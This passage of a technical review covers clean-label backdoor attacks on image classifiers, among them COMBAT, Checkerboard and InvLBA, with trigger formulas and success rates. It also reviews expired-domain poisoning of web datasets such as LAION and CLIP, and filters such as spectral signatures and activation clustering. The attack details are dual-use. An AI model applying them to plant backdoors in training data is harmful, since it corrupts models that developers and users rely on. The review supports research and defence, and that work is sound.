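Here $T_\phi(x)$ is the image with its trigger and $\delta_\phi(x)$ is the pattern added to it. The first term rewards triggers that make the poisoned surrogate output the target class, and the second keeps the pattern small. The third requires a separate network, trained only on clean images, to still classify the triggered image correctly.

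Huynh and colleagues added the third term because the generator otherwise learned to make adversarial perturbations. Without the term, the trigger had an ASR of 94.7% on a poisoned CIFAR-10 network and 91.3% on a network trained without poisons. Adding the term changed these rates to 97.7% and 6.6%. So when an attacker has optimised the trigger, a high ASR is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the attacker also tests the trigger on an unpoisoned network.

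Because some detectors look for fine-grained detail, the generator also removes it from its pattern and slightly blurs the finished image. These measures and the joint training make COMBAT more demanding than Narcissus. The attacker needs images from every class to train the generator, the surrogate and the clean network. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, though knowing it can help. Triggers made with one type of residual network had an ASR of at least 87% against three other architectures trained on CIFAR-10, but only 23% against a vision transformer trained on ten ImageNet classes.

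Huynh and colleagues compared COMBAT with Narcissus on CIFAR-10 in three settings. They left out the threefold amplification that Narcissus normally uses at test time.

| Share of training set poisoned | Limit | ASR, Narcissus | ASR, COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (half the target class) | 10 levels | 89.1% | 97.7% |
| 5% (half the target class) | 4 levels | 70.1% | 83.2% |
| 0.05% (25 images) | 16 levels | 47.9% | 72.3% |

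The last row uses the same dataset, poison rate and limit as the test in which Zeng and colleagues reported 97.4% for Narcissus. The most obvious reason for the lower figure is that the last row's test did not use amplification, though the two groups also used slightly different networks and attacked different classes. With amplification, the pattern can change pixel values by up to 48 levels at test time, so the limit of 16 indicates how visible Narcissus is only in the training data.

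### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker can also get more from each poison by choosing hard images. Nguyen and colleagues, whose results on CIFAR-10 showed how large the gain can be, see this as a way to recover an advantage of dirty-label attacks, which always put the trigger on images whose content doesn't match the label. In one of their tests they measured difficulty by the EL2N score, the length of the difference between the network's vector of class probabilities and the correct answer:

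$$\text{EL2N}(x, y) = \|p(x) - e_y\|_2$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The score is near zero for an image that the network classifies correctly with confidence.

*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) selects images that the network often classifies correctly and then misclassifies later in training, as Gao and colleagues also did. On CIFAR-10, at a mixing ratio of 0.01, the paper's selection method, FUS++, achieved an attack success rate of 92.3%, compared with 87.1% for randomly chosen images. The paper covers backdoor attacks in general, and random selection already worked well, so the gain is a poor guide to how much selection helps a weak clean-label attack.

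Selecting which images to poison doesn't change how the trigger looks, so an attacker can combine it with most other methods. Narcissus still uses randomly chosen images. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* criticises research on selection for treating image selection separately from the choice of trigger, and for ignoring that a trigger may be easier to see on some images than on others.

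### Checkerboard: a trigger that needs no data

In *Checkerboard* (May 2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues derived a trigger from a general property of photographs, without training a network or looking at any images. The trigger brightens and darkens alternate pixels by the same small amount, in a chessboard pattern. Their work challenges the suggestion from Narcissus and COMBAT that a good trigger requires a surrogate and a long search.

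The derivation starts from the idea that a network will learn a pattern more easily if it stands out from the natural variation between images. Suppose that images have a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each pixel value varies and how strongly it varies together with the others. Adding a trigger δ at strength α shifts every image by αδ. Along a direction w, the squared shift relative to the natural variation is

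$$\frac{(w^\top \alpha\delta)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

This is the Fisher discriminant ratio, a standard measure of how well a straight line through the data separates two groups. In the best direction, it equals

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

so the attacker wants the δ that maximises $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ without exceeding the limit on each pixel.

Two neighbouring pixels show which changes this favours. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, since neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. Brightening both by one unit gives a value of about 1.05. Brightening one and darkening the other by one unit gives 20, about 19 times as much for the same change per pixel. Whole areas of natural images are often brighter or darker, but two neighbours seldom differ sharply, so a consistent difference between them stands out.

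The attacker can't see the victim's data and so doesn't know Σ. Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a simple model in which each pixel tends to resemble the pixels directly above, below and beside it. They also make the pattern the same in all three colour channels. If g is the pattern, with values between −1 and 1, the attacker then maximises

$$\lambda \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

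where the first sum covers all pairs of neighbours and λ, β and the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive. Each difference between neighbours contributes most when one value is 1 and the other is −1, and each squared value is greatest at either extreme. A checkerboard achieves the maximum for every term at once, because all the neighbours of a light square are dark. The solution is therefore

$$g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$$

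for the pixel in row u and column v, or the same pattern with light and dark reversed. The exact values of λ, β and the weights don't matter.

The attacker adds this pattern to randomly chosen images from the target class. The attacker needs those images to make the poisons, but can design the trigger knowing only that the victim is classifying ordinary photographs. Making the poisons took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset, whereas most attacks that use a surrogate or a search took about 1,000 to 100,000 seconds.

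### Does the theory explain the success?

The derivation shows which pattern stands out most under a simple model of images, but it does not prove that a network will learn that pattern best. Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate question. They tested eight patterns on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisons and a limit of 10 levels.

| Pattern | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.2% |
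| Computed from the real covariance, in colour | 10.2% |
| Checkerboard with squares 2 pixels wide | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Computed from the real covariance, same in all colour channels | 93.5% |
| Checkerboard with squares 1 pixel wide | 95.7% |

The results only partly support the theory. The checkerboard worked best, and the pattern computed from the real covariance with equal colour channels looked much like it and worked nearly as well. But the colour pattern, which was meant to maximise the original formula without restrictions, mostly failed. A pattern can evidently stand out statistically without being easy for a network to learn. Most of the improvement came from the restriction to brightness, which Yang and colleagues justify with a general argument about what networks respond to. The theory also gives horizontal and vertical stripes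 equal scores, yet their ASRs were 26 points apart.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an ASR of 74.4% with a single poison, which rose to 95.9% when the trigger was 1.5 times as strong at test time. With 20 poisons, the ASR averaged 93.0% across all ten target classes. A network trained without poisons classified only 5.2% of images with the trigger as the target class, so the poisoned networks had learned their response to the trigger from the poisons.

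The next table compares Checkerboard with other attacks that Yang and colleagues ran under the same conditions, with 20 poisons on CIFAR-10 and a training limit of 10 levels. For methods that need a surrogate, they gave the attacker one with the victim's architecture.

| Attack | Images needed to design the attack | ASR | ASR with the test trigger 1.5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal stripes | None | 0.4% | 0.4% |
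| Label-consistent | All classes | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Narcissus | Target class and related public images | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| COMBAT | All classes | 6.1% | 23.2% |
| Checkerboard | None | 95.7% | 99.8% |

These conditions are harsh for the older attacks. Barni and colleagues, for example, designed theirs to poison at least 20% of a class, but here it poisoned only 0.4%. The figure for Narcissus is also far below the 47.9% that Huynh and colleagues measured without amplification, but they used 25 poisons and a limit of 16. The comparison supports the claim that Checkerboard works with a smaller budget, though the other attacks may still work at their recommended settings.

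Checkerboard needed many more poisons on larger images. On 100 classes from ImageNet, with a limit of 16 levels, its ASR was 83.8% with 520 poisons but only 59.2% with 460. The 520 poisons made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. COMBAT reached 57.7% with the same limit and 520 poisons. Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were also harder to attack, with ASRs of 35.8% and 50.2% for the two that Yang and colleagues tested.

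Averaging neighbouring pixels cancels out the fine pattern, and strong blurring of the test images reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. Shrinking images before training would presumably weaken the pattern in a similar way, so the attacker benefits from knowing the final image size. Larger squares survive blurring better but have a weaker effect, and Yang and colleagues compensated by raising the number of poisons from 20 to 100.

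### InvLBA: triggers in generated training images

Developers who have few images sometimes use a diffusion model to produce more. Such a model learns to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Xiang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image called its latent representation. To make a variant of a real photograph, the developer adds noise to the photograph's latent representation and then uses the model to remove the noise.

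An attacker who supplies such variants could add an ordinary trigger to the finished pictures, but Xiang and colleagues found that this worked poorly. Their own method, InvLBA, published in February 2026, changes the latent representation $z_t$ partway through the process:

$$z'_t = (1+w)\,z_t + b$$

Every poison uses the same w and b. The model then removes the remaining noise, which makes the change harder to see. To find w and b, the attacker encodes real images from all classes, applies the change, and adjusts w and b until a surrogate classifies the resulting pictures as the target class. Passing the surrogate's gradient back through every denoising step is impractical, so during this search the attacker estimates the finished picture in a single step.

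The attacker therefore needs the developer's original images from every class, control over how the new images are made and, in the main tests, the victim's architecture. Poisons made up 20% of the target class, so the method doesn't reduce the number needed. The ASR was 98.3% on a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 original images per class, 72.4% on ten ImageNet classes and 39.9% on a set of 196 car models. On the same version of CIFAR-10 and at the same poison rate, COMBAT reached 8.8% on generated images and Narcissus 6.4%. Those two attacks limit pixel changes, whereas InvLBA limits how much the latent representation changes, so the comparison doesn't control for visibility.

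Xiang and colleagues tested whether people could spot the poisoned images. Twenty participants tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They picked the wrong image about 80% of the time, as they would have by guessing.

Xiang and colleagues' explanation for why older triggers fail on generated images is less convincing. It starts from a theorem that puts an upper limit on the attack's error, and this limit is lower when a clean network has low confidence in a poison's label. As they expected, this confidence was lower for natural poisons (0.33) than for generated ones (0.45) on the ten ImageNet classes. On a set of pet photographs it barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, yet the ASR of Narcissus fell from 32.4% to 11.2%. Narcissus is also designed to raise this confidence. An attack can do well without meeting the theorem's condition, because the theorem gives only an upper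 limit on the error, but confidence can't be the whole explanation.

The main InvLBA results also lack a control that Huynh and colleagues used, which is to test the trigger on a network trained without poisons. This test would show how much of the trigger's success comes from a backdoor. It is needed because InvLBA searches for a change that makes a surrogate model assign images of every class to the target class, and a similar search in COMBAT, run without a safeguard, produced a trigger that fooled unpoisoned networks.

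## How well do these attacks work outside their authors' own conditions?

The success rates given so far come mostly from each attack's inventors, who also chose the network, the trigger and the number of poisoned images. Other researchers have reproduced the label-consistent and hidden-trigger attacks under roughly the original conditions, but small changes often made them fail. An attacker can easily get altered images into web data, but supplying a tenth or more of one class is much harder.

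### Changing one condition at a time

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt each attack on CIFAR-10 as faithfully as they could, then varied the conditions. For the label-consistent attack, they made 500 poisons with perturbations limited to 16 levels per pixel and a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in one corner, and trained a narrow residual network from scratch. For the hidden-trigger attack, they made 800 poisons for an 8-by-8-pixel trigger and trained a new last layer on a version of AlexNet.

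Most experiments had 100 trials, each with randomly chosen classes and images. A trial succeeded if the network assigned one triggered test image to the target class. The share of successful trials estimates the average attack success rate, with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. This share could be the same whether an attack works moderately well on every pair of classes or works perfectly on some pairs and never on others.

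| Condition | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiments | 86% | 69% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel limit of 8 levels | 10% | 59% |
| Training with data augmentation | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's | 86% | 2% |

The label-consistent attack worked almost as well on ResNet-18, so its success didn't depend on one unusual network. The first and last rows are the same because the surrogate already had a different architecture from the victim in the first experiment. The near-total failure under augmentation is unsurprising because Schwarzschild and colleagues put the trigger in only one corner, whereas Turner and colleagues had designed a four-corner version for augmentation.

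Some later studies favour the attacker by leaving out data augmentation. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which proposes a defence, tests ten attacks without augmentation because it hinders the backdoor.

The trigger probably explains much of the fall from 86% to 10% at the lower pixel limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues define the attack so that the limit applies to the finished poisoned image, including the trigger. A limit of 8 levels therefore allows a trigger only half as strong as the faintest one Turner and colleagues tested. The trigger's pattern also mattered. The label-consistent attack succeeded only 2% of the time when it used the hidden-trigger attack's patch, shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels.

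The lower limit had much less effect on the hidden-trigger attack, as Saha and colleagues also found in their own tests. Even the 10-point drop in the table is uncertain, because the paper gives the limit in the original-style experiment as 16 levels in one place and 8 in another.

### Does it matter what the extractor learned from?

Schwarzschild and colleagues criticise earlier transfer-learning experiments because the victim's training images came from the same dataset as the extractor's. A real developer would usually take an extractor trained on one dataset and apply it to another. The researchers therefore pre-trained extractors on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 different classes, and trained the last layer on CIFAR-10. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate was 69% in the original-style experiment but 25% in this one.

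However, this test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18. On a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10 itself, the attack succeeded only 18% of the time, so the separate dataset doesn't appear to have hurt it, and the change of network better explains the drop.

Knowing the victim's feature extractor mattered far more, since poisons made on AlexNet worked only 2% of the time against ResNet-18. Goldblum and colleagues describe how an attacker who is unsure which public network the victim uses could collect many of them and make poisons that cause feature collisions on all of them.

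Feature collision attacks on single images provide some evidence for this strategy. With 250 poisons and a frozen extractor that the attacker had not seen, Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the success rate from 17% to 69% by using several architectures instead of one. They did not test this strategy on the hidden-trigger attack.

### The same rules for every attack

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues let every attack change each pixel by at most 8 levels and gave every backdoor attack a trigger of 5 by 5 pixels. The transfer test on CIFAR-10 used 2,500 training images, 250 from each class, and a ResNet-18 feature extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100. The attacker could alter 25 of the training images, or 10% of the target class. In the test that trained a network from scratch, the attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 training images.

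A second set of tests used TinyImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, and allowed 250 poisoned images. The table includes Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the test image it targets with poisoned images in feature space.

| Test | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, known frozen extractor | 5.0% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, unknown frozen extractor | 6.5% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
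| CIFAR-10, training from scratch | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet, known frozen extractor | 3.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% |
| TinyImageNet, unknown frozen extractor | 1.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| TinyImageNet, training from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

(The paper and the leaderboard that Schwarzschild and colleagues published both give 2.67% for the hidden-trigger attack from scratch on CIFAR-10, but the results for the three networks, 0%, 4% and 1%, average 1.67%.)

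Both attacks essentially failed. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, an unpoisoned ResNet-18 classified about 80% of test images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2% of images would be assigned to the target class without any attack. An appendix reports even lower success rates for the known extractor, 3% for the label-consistent attack and 2% for the hidden-trigger attack. The zero success rates for training from scratch on TinyImageNet come from only 25 trials, so the true rate could still be around 10%.

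Adding more poisons did not help the hidden-trigger attack. With a known feature extractor, it succeeded in 7% of trials with 50 poisons, 2% with 100 and 10% with 250. The original feature collision attack, which targets a single image, succeeded in 93% of trials with 250 poisons. Poisons whose pixels changed by at most 8 levels could evidently match one image, but a backdoor has to work across a whole range of images containing the trigger.

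The small trigger is another likely cause. In the original-style experiment, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time with an 8-pixel trigger, 33% with a 5-pixel trigger and 20% with a 3-pixel trigger. The benchmark therefore shows that both attacks are weak when the poisons are faint and the trigger is small. It is poor evidence of how well they work with a larger trigger, or of how well the label-consistent attack works with a stronger trigger in all four corners.

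### Later tests of the label-consistent attack

Other groups have obtained very different success rates with the label-consistent attack. *HaS-Nets* (2020) reports a rerun of the GAN version with 25% of the target class poisoned. Before any defence, the ASR was 93% on CIFAR-10 but 61% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives results for an attack labelled "Clean Label", apparently the same method. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASR was 12%, 22% and 80% in three settings, and on TinyImageNet it was 4%.

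*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 12 attacks and 16 defences on four datasets and four networks. It includes the label-consistent attack, but the hidden-trigger attack is not among the 16 attacks in its software. Wu, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the label-consistent trigger from 0.1 to 1 and found that the ASR fell significantly at strengths below 0.2. If 1 means full strength, this threshold is about 50 levels, well above the 16 levels that worked for Turner and colleagues with 300 or more poisons.

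The poison rates in *BackdoorBench* range from 0.1% to 10% of the training set, and on CIFAR-10 the 10% rate means poisoning the whole target class. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) uses the 10% rate for the faint stripes of Barni and colleagues and reports an ASR of 98.3%. But clean accuracy was 84.5%, compared with the 93.7% that Wu and colleagues measured for the same type of network trained without poisons. Turner and colleagues saw a similar loss when they poisoned a whole class.

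High poison rates can also make a defence look better than it is. Wu and colleagues tested one that sets aside the training images whose loss falls fastest. All 500 images the defence set aside were poisons when the label-consistent attack poisoned the whole target class, but none were when the attack poisoned half the class.

Papers were still difficult to compare in 2026. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks: A Survey* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 methods and proposed a standard way of reporting results.

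### How much of a class could an attacker supply?

In Saha and colleagues' main experiment with the hidden-trigger attack, one in nine images of the target class was poisoned, compared with about a third in the tests with 1,000 classes.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether a single web source could realistically supply that many images. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class, and the five largest together supplied 27 on average. Dogs were the only class in which one source supplied more than one image in nine, and an attacker would have had to control that source and alter nearly all of its images to poison that share. Poisoning a third of a class would usually take more than the five largest sources combined.

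The label-consistent attack needs about 6% of the class on CIFAR-10, which is within reach of the largest source for most of these searches. But the percentage alone doesn't determine success. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the overall poison rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set:

| Poisons | Training images | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | 55% |
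| 200 | 20,000 | 4% | 56% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68% | 62% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92% | 53% |

The label-consistent attack needed several hundred poisons to work, even when they made up a fixed share of the data. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore not enough to predict whether this attack will work on a smaller dataset. The hidden-trigger attack was much less sensitive to dataset size, at least when the victim trained only the last layer.

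### Buying a place in a web dataset

Attackers can also poison large web datasets. Many of these are lists of image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could replace pictures between the time the list is compiled and the time a user downloads them. Internet domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them and put new pictures at the old addresses.

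An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for less than $60 a year. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six domains from each of ten datasets and recording the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but returned only error messages.

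If an attacker buys control of 0.01% of a dataset and those images are typical of it, the attacker controls about 0.01% of each class, far less than a tenth. Carlini and colleagues note that a buyer can instead choose domains whose captions mention a particular subject, which would concentrate the poisons. How large a share of one class the buyer could control this way depends on how many suitable domains have expired.

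This attacker may not need clean-label poisons. The captions are fixed, but the attacker can create a wrong label by replacing a picture of a bird with one of a dog. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on uncurated data don't have to survive human inspection. Clean-label poisons become useful if the victim checks whether pictures match their captions.

As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend that datasets include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. They say that six of the ten datasets now follow their recommendation, but three datasets published after the first version of their paper had no hashes. Hashes would not stop someone who posts clean-label poisons on their own website before the dataset's creators collect the images.

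### Compression and cameras

Poisoned images have to keep their faint changes until the victim trains on them. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, and a downloader may do so again. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in April 2022, about 175 million images no longer closely matched the dataset's original records. Some had changed completely, so the figure doesn't measure compression, but it shows that an attacker can't count on a file staying the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test compression.

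At test time, a camera also has to capture a physical trigger well enough for the attack to work. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments in which sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes were often highly effective triggers but were sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A large trigger should be easier for a camera to capture, but Schwarzschild and colleagues note that an attacker may need a small one to avoid getting caught.

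### Newer pre-trained networks

Neither benchmark tests the hidden-trigger attack on a vision transformer. Schwarzschild and colleagues used only convolutional networks, and Wu and colleagues included a transformer but not the attack. The best evidence on transformers still comes from two studies. Subramanya and colleagues (2022) tested linear probing and found that success varied widely between transformers, and Dao and colleagues (2026) tested a single small transformer.

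Carlini and colleagues report a related result for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and that many developers use as a feature extractor. They trained a CLIP model on a local copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a separate test with 1,000 poisoned images, it made an image safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

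These were targeted attacks without a trigger, and they poisoned CLIP's own training data. A hidden-trigger attacker would usually leave the public extractor unchanged and poison the smaller dataset on which a developer trains a new last layer or fine-tunes the network. We therefore can't tell from the CLIP experiment how well such an attack would work on CLIP, or on DINO, a family of extractors trained without labels.

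### Have real attackers done this?

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They checked two datasets for signs of such an attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M, a set of about 3 million captioned images, the only match was a domain owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found no match in LAION-400M.

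This search could detect someone who had bought an expired domain, but not someone who had posted poisoned images on their own site from the start. It is therefore weak evidence about clean-label backdoors, which an attacker could plant without buying an expired domain.

Goldblum and colleagues mention other cases of training data manipulation, involving Tay, a chatbot that users manipulated in 2016, and commercial spam filters, but neither involved a backdoor in an image classifier. Researchers have also used targeted poisoning successfully against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for its customers.

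Feature collision can also be used defensively. Goldblum and colleagues describe Fawkes, a tool that alters people's photographs before they post them, so that face recognition systems trained on the photographs fail to recognise those people. Fawkes worked on classifiers trained on small datasets but was ineffective against real-world systems in later tests.

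## How do filters look for poisoned images in a network's representations?

Checking labels won't find poisoned images that are correctly labeled. A representation-based filter instead examines how a trained network represents each training image, and removes images whose representations look unusual for their class. It relies on latent separability, the assumption that the poisoned and clean images of a class form distinct groups in the feature space. Five well-known filters, published between 2018 and 2022, differ mainly in how they look for the poisoned group.

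### The shared procedure

Filters that clean a training set generally work like this:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poisons.
2. Run every training image through this network and record its representation.
3. Sort the representations by label and look for a second group within each class.
4. Remove the images in the second group.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

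The filter needs a network that has learned the trigger, so defenders train it on the data that might be poisoned. Training strengthens the network's response to the trigger, which moves the poisons away from the clean images in feature space. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that their filter did not work on raw pixels. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, separated poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy using a network's activations, but only 58.6% using pixels.

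Both groups tested mislabelled poisons. Chen and colleagues suggest that their filter works because the network still has to tell ordinary trucks and deer apart, so a truck labelled "deer" should look unusual among real deer. This argument doesn't apply to a correctly labelled poison, because the image really does show a deer.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues search each class along a single direction, the one in which its representations vary most. If f(x) is the representation of image x, the filter treats each class as follows:

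1. Compute the average representation, $\bar{f}$, and subtract it from every representation in the class.
2. Put the results in a matrix with one row per image, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction of greatest variation, scaled to length 1.
3. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its position along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left((f(x_i) - \bar{f}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

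4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisons.

The filter removes more images than the assumed number of poisons because some clean images also have high scores. The target class is unknown, so the filter removes the same number from every class. A developer who assumed 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 would remove 750 images from each of the ten classes, or about 15% of the data, and most of those images would be clean.

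The direction of greatest variation is useful because a second group stretches the class. Suppose that poisons make up a share ε of the class, and that Δ is the difference between the average representations of the two groups. (Here ε has nothing to do with the limit on pixel changes.) The covariance matrix of the whole class is then

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

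The last term adds variance only along the line between the two averages. If this term is large enough, that line becomes the direction of greatest variation, and the poisoned images lie far out along it.

Tran and colleagues measured this effect for two dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The top singular value, which measures how widely a class spreads along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when they added airplanes labelled "bird" and from 1,017 to 1,884 when they added cars labelled "cat". After poisoning, the second-largest values were 1,207 and 1,031, close to the largest values before. Apparently the poisoned images created a new direction of greatest variation, and the old one became the second greatest.

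In the worst of the tests with 250 poisoned images, the filter left 57 in the training set, too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, 2.0% of triggered images received the target label, compared with 74.2% before filtering and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The filter also worked on a more varied class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and added poisoned cars to it, the filter removed every poisoned image.

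### When is separation guaranteed?

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about how far apart the two groups must be. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and let $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$ be their averages. The filter's scores are guaranteed to separate the groups if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

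for a poison share ε below one half. Taking the square root gives the distance in units of σ, which is at least the standard deviation of either group in any direction. The table applies the formula to a class of 5,000 images.

| Poisons in the class | In-class poison rate | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 39σ |
| 75 | 1.5% | 20σ |
| 250 | 5% | 11σ |
| 500 | 10% | 7.7σ |
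| 1,250 | 25% | 4.9σ |

When there are fewer poisons, their representations must lie farther from the rest of the class to be detected, because a small group adds less to the class's overall spread. An attack that needs few poisons is harder to catch this way, unless each poison also lies farther out.

The lemma guarantees only partial separation, with less than a share ε of the clean images above the cut-off and less than a share ε of the poisons below it. With 250 poisons in a class of 5,000, up to 12 poisons could be below the cut-off and up to 237 clean images above it. The lemma also assumes idealised distributions. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues prove a version with a constant of 10 instead of 6, which raises the required distance at a 5% poisoning rate from 11σ to 14σ.

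The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter can work well when the groups are much closer together. The proof first shows that a large enough gap forces v to point roughly from one group towards the other. It then uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a share $\sigma^2/t^2$ of a group lies more than t from its average along any direction. The inequality holds for distributions of any shape, so the required gap is larger than some of them need. If both groups were bell-shaped, with the same spread in every direction, a gap of about 4σ would be enough at a 5% rate.

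The singular values for the birds and cats give estimates of the actual distances. Tran and colleagues don't give the number of poisons for those measurements, but they say that 5% was too few to install these two backdoors and 10% was enough. If they added 500 poisons to 5,000 clean images, the averages were about 4.0 and 5.6 clean standard deviations apart. The lemma would require 8.1, yet in all their tests with 500 poisons on the same type of network, the filter left at most seven poisons in the data.

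### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues divide each class into two clusters and then decide whether either one is suspicious:

1. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every image in the class.
2. Reduce them to about ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. Distances tell near and far points apart poorly when there are thousands of dimensions.
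3. Split the images with 2-means clustering. This places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
4. Decide whether one of the clusters consists of poisons.

The last step is necessary because 2-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to make the decision.

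The relative size of the clusters can indicate poisoning. In tests, clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70% to 30% the most uneven division. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters nearly always contained 85% and 15% of the images. A developer who assumes a maximum poison rate can therefore treat any cluster with a smaller share of the class as suspicious.

**Silhouette score.** This compares each image's average distance to the other images in its own cluster, a, with its average distance to those in the other cluster, b:

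$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average score over all images is high when the class really consists of two groups. If it exceeds a threshold, the developer treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, which assumes that poisons make up less than half of the class. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but the scores of clean and poisoned classes overlapped. Clean classes scored up to 0.11, and two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

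In **reclassification**, the developer trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If most of them receive their original label, the cluster is probably clean. If more of them go to some other class, the cluster is probably poisoned, and the images probably came from that class. The number of images that received their original label, divided by the number that went to the other class, was at most 0.13 for the poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for the clean ones.

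Chen and colleagues recommend reclassification, although it requires extra training. The method relies heavily on poisoned images being mislabelled, because a newly trained network may well give a correctly labelled one the label it already has.

The filter also needs a poisoned group large enough to attract a cluster of its own. A simplified calculation, which leaves out the reduction to ten numbers, shows why. The 2-means method tries to minimise the average squared distance between images and their cluster's centre. Cutting a bell-shaped group in half lowers this average by about 0.64σ². Isolating a share ε of poisons at a distance D lowers it by

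$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$$

For a split that separates the poisons from the clean images to be better than one that divides the clean images in half, the poisons must be at least about 3.7σ away at a 5% poisoning rate and 12.6σ away at 0.4%. A small group of poisons closer than that will probably be grouped with one half of the clean images.

In the published tests, Chen and colleagues used larger groups, poisoning 10% to 33% of each target class. On traffic signs, they could not install a backdoor with 10% or less. At rates of 10% to 33%, clustering separated poisons from clean images almost perfectly, even when they combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisons from three other digits.

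### SPECTRE: rescaling the feature space

Spectral signatures can fail if the clean images vary a lot in a direction unrelated to the trigger. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found this in *SPECTRE* with an attack on CIFAR-10 that changes a single pixel and mislabels trucks as deer. With 500 poisons, filtering by spectral signatures reduced the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, it barely changed, from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter removed clean images and left most of the poisons.

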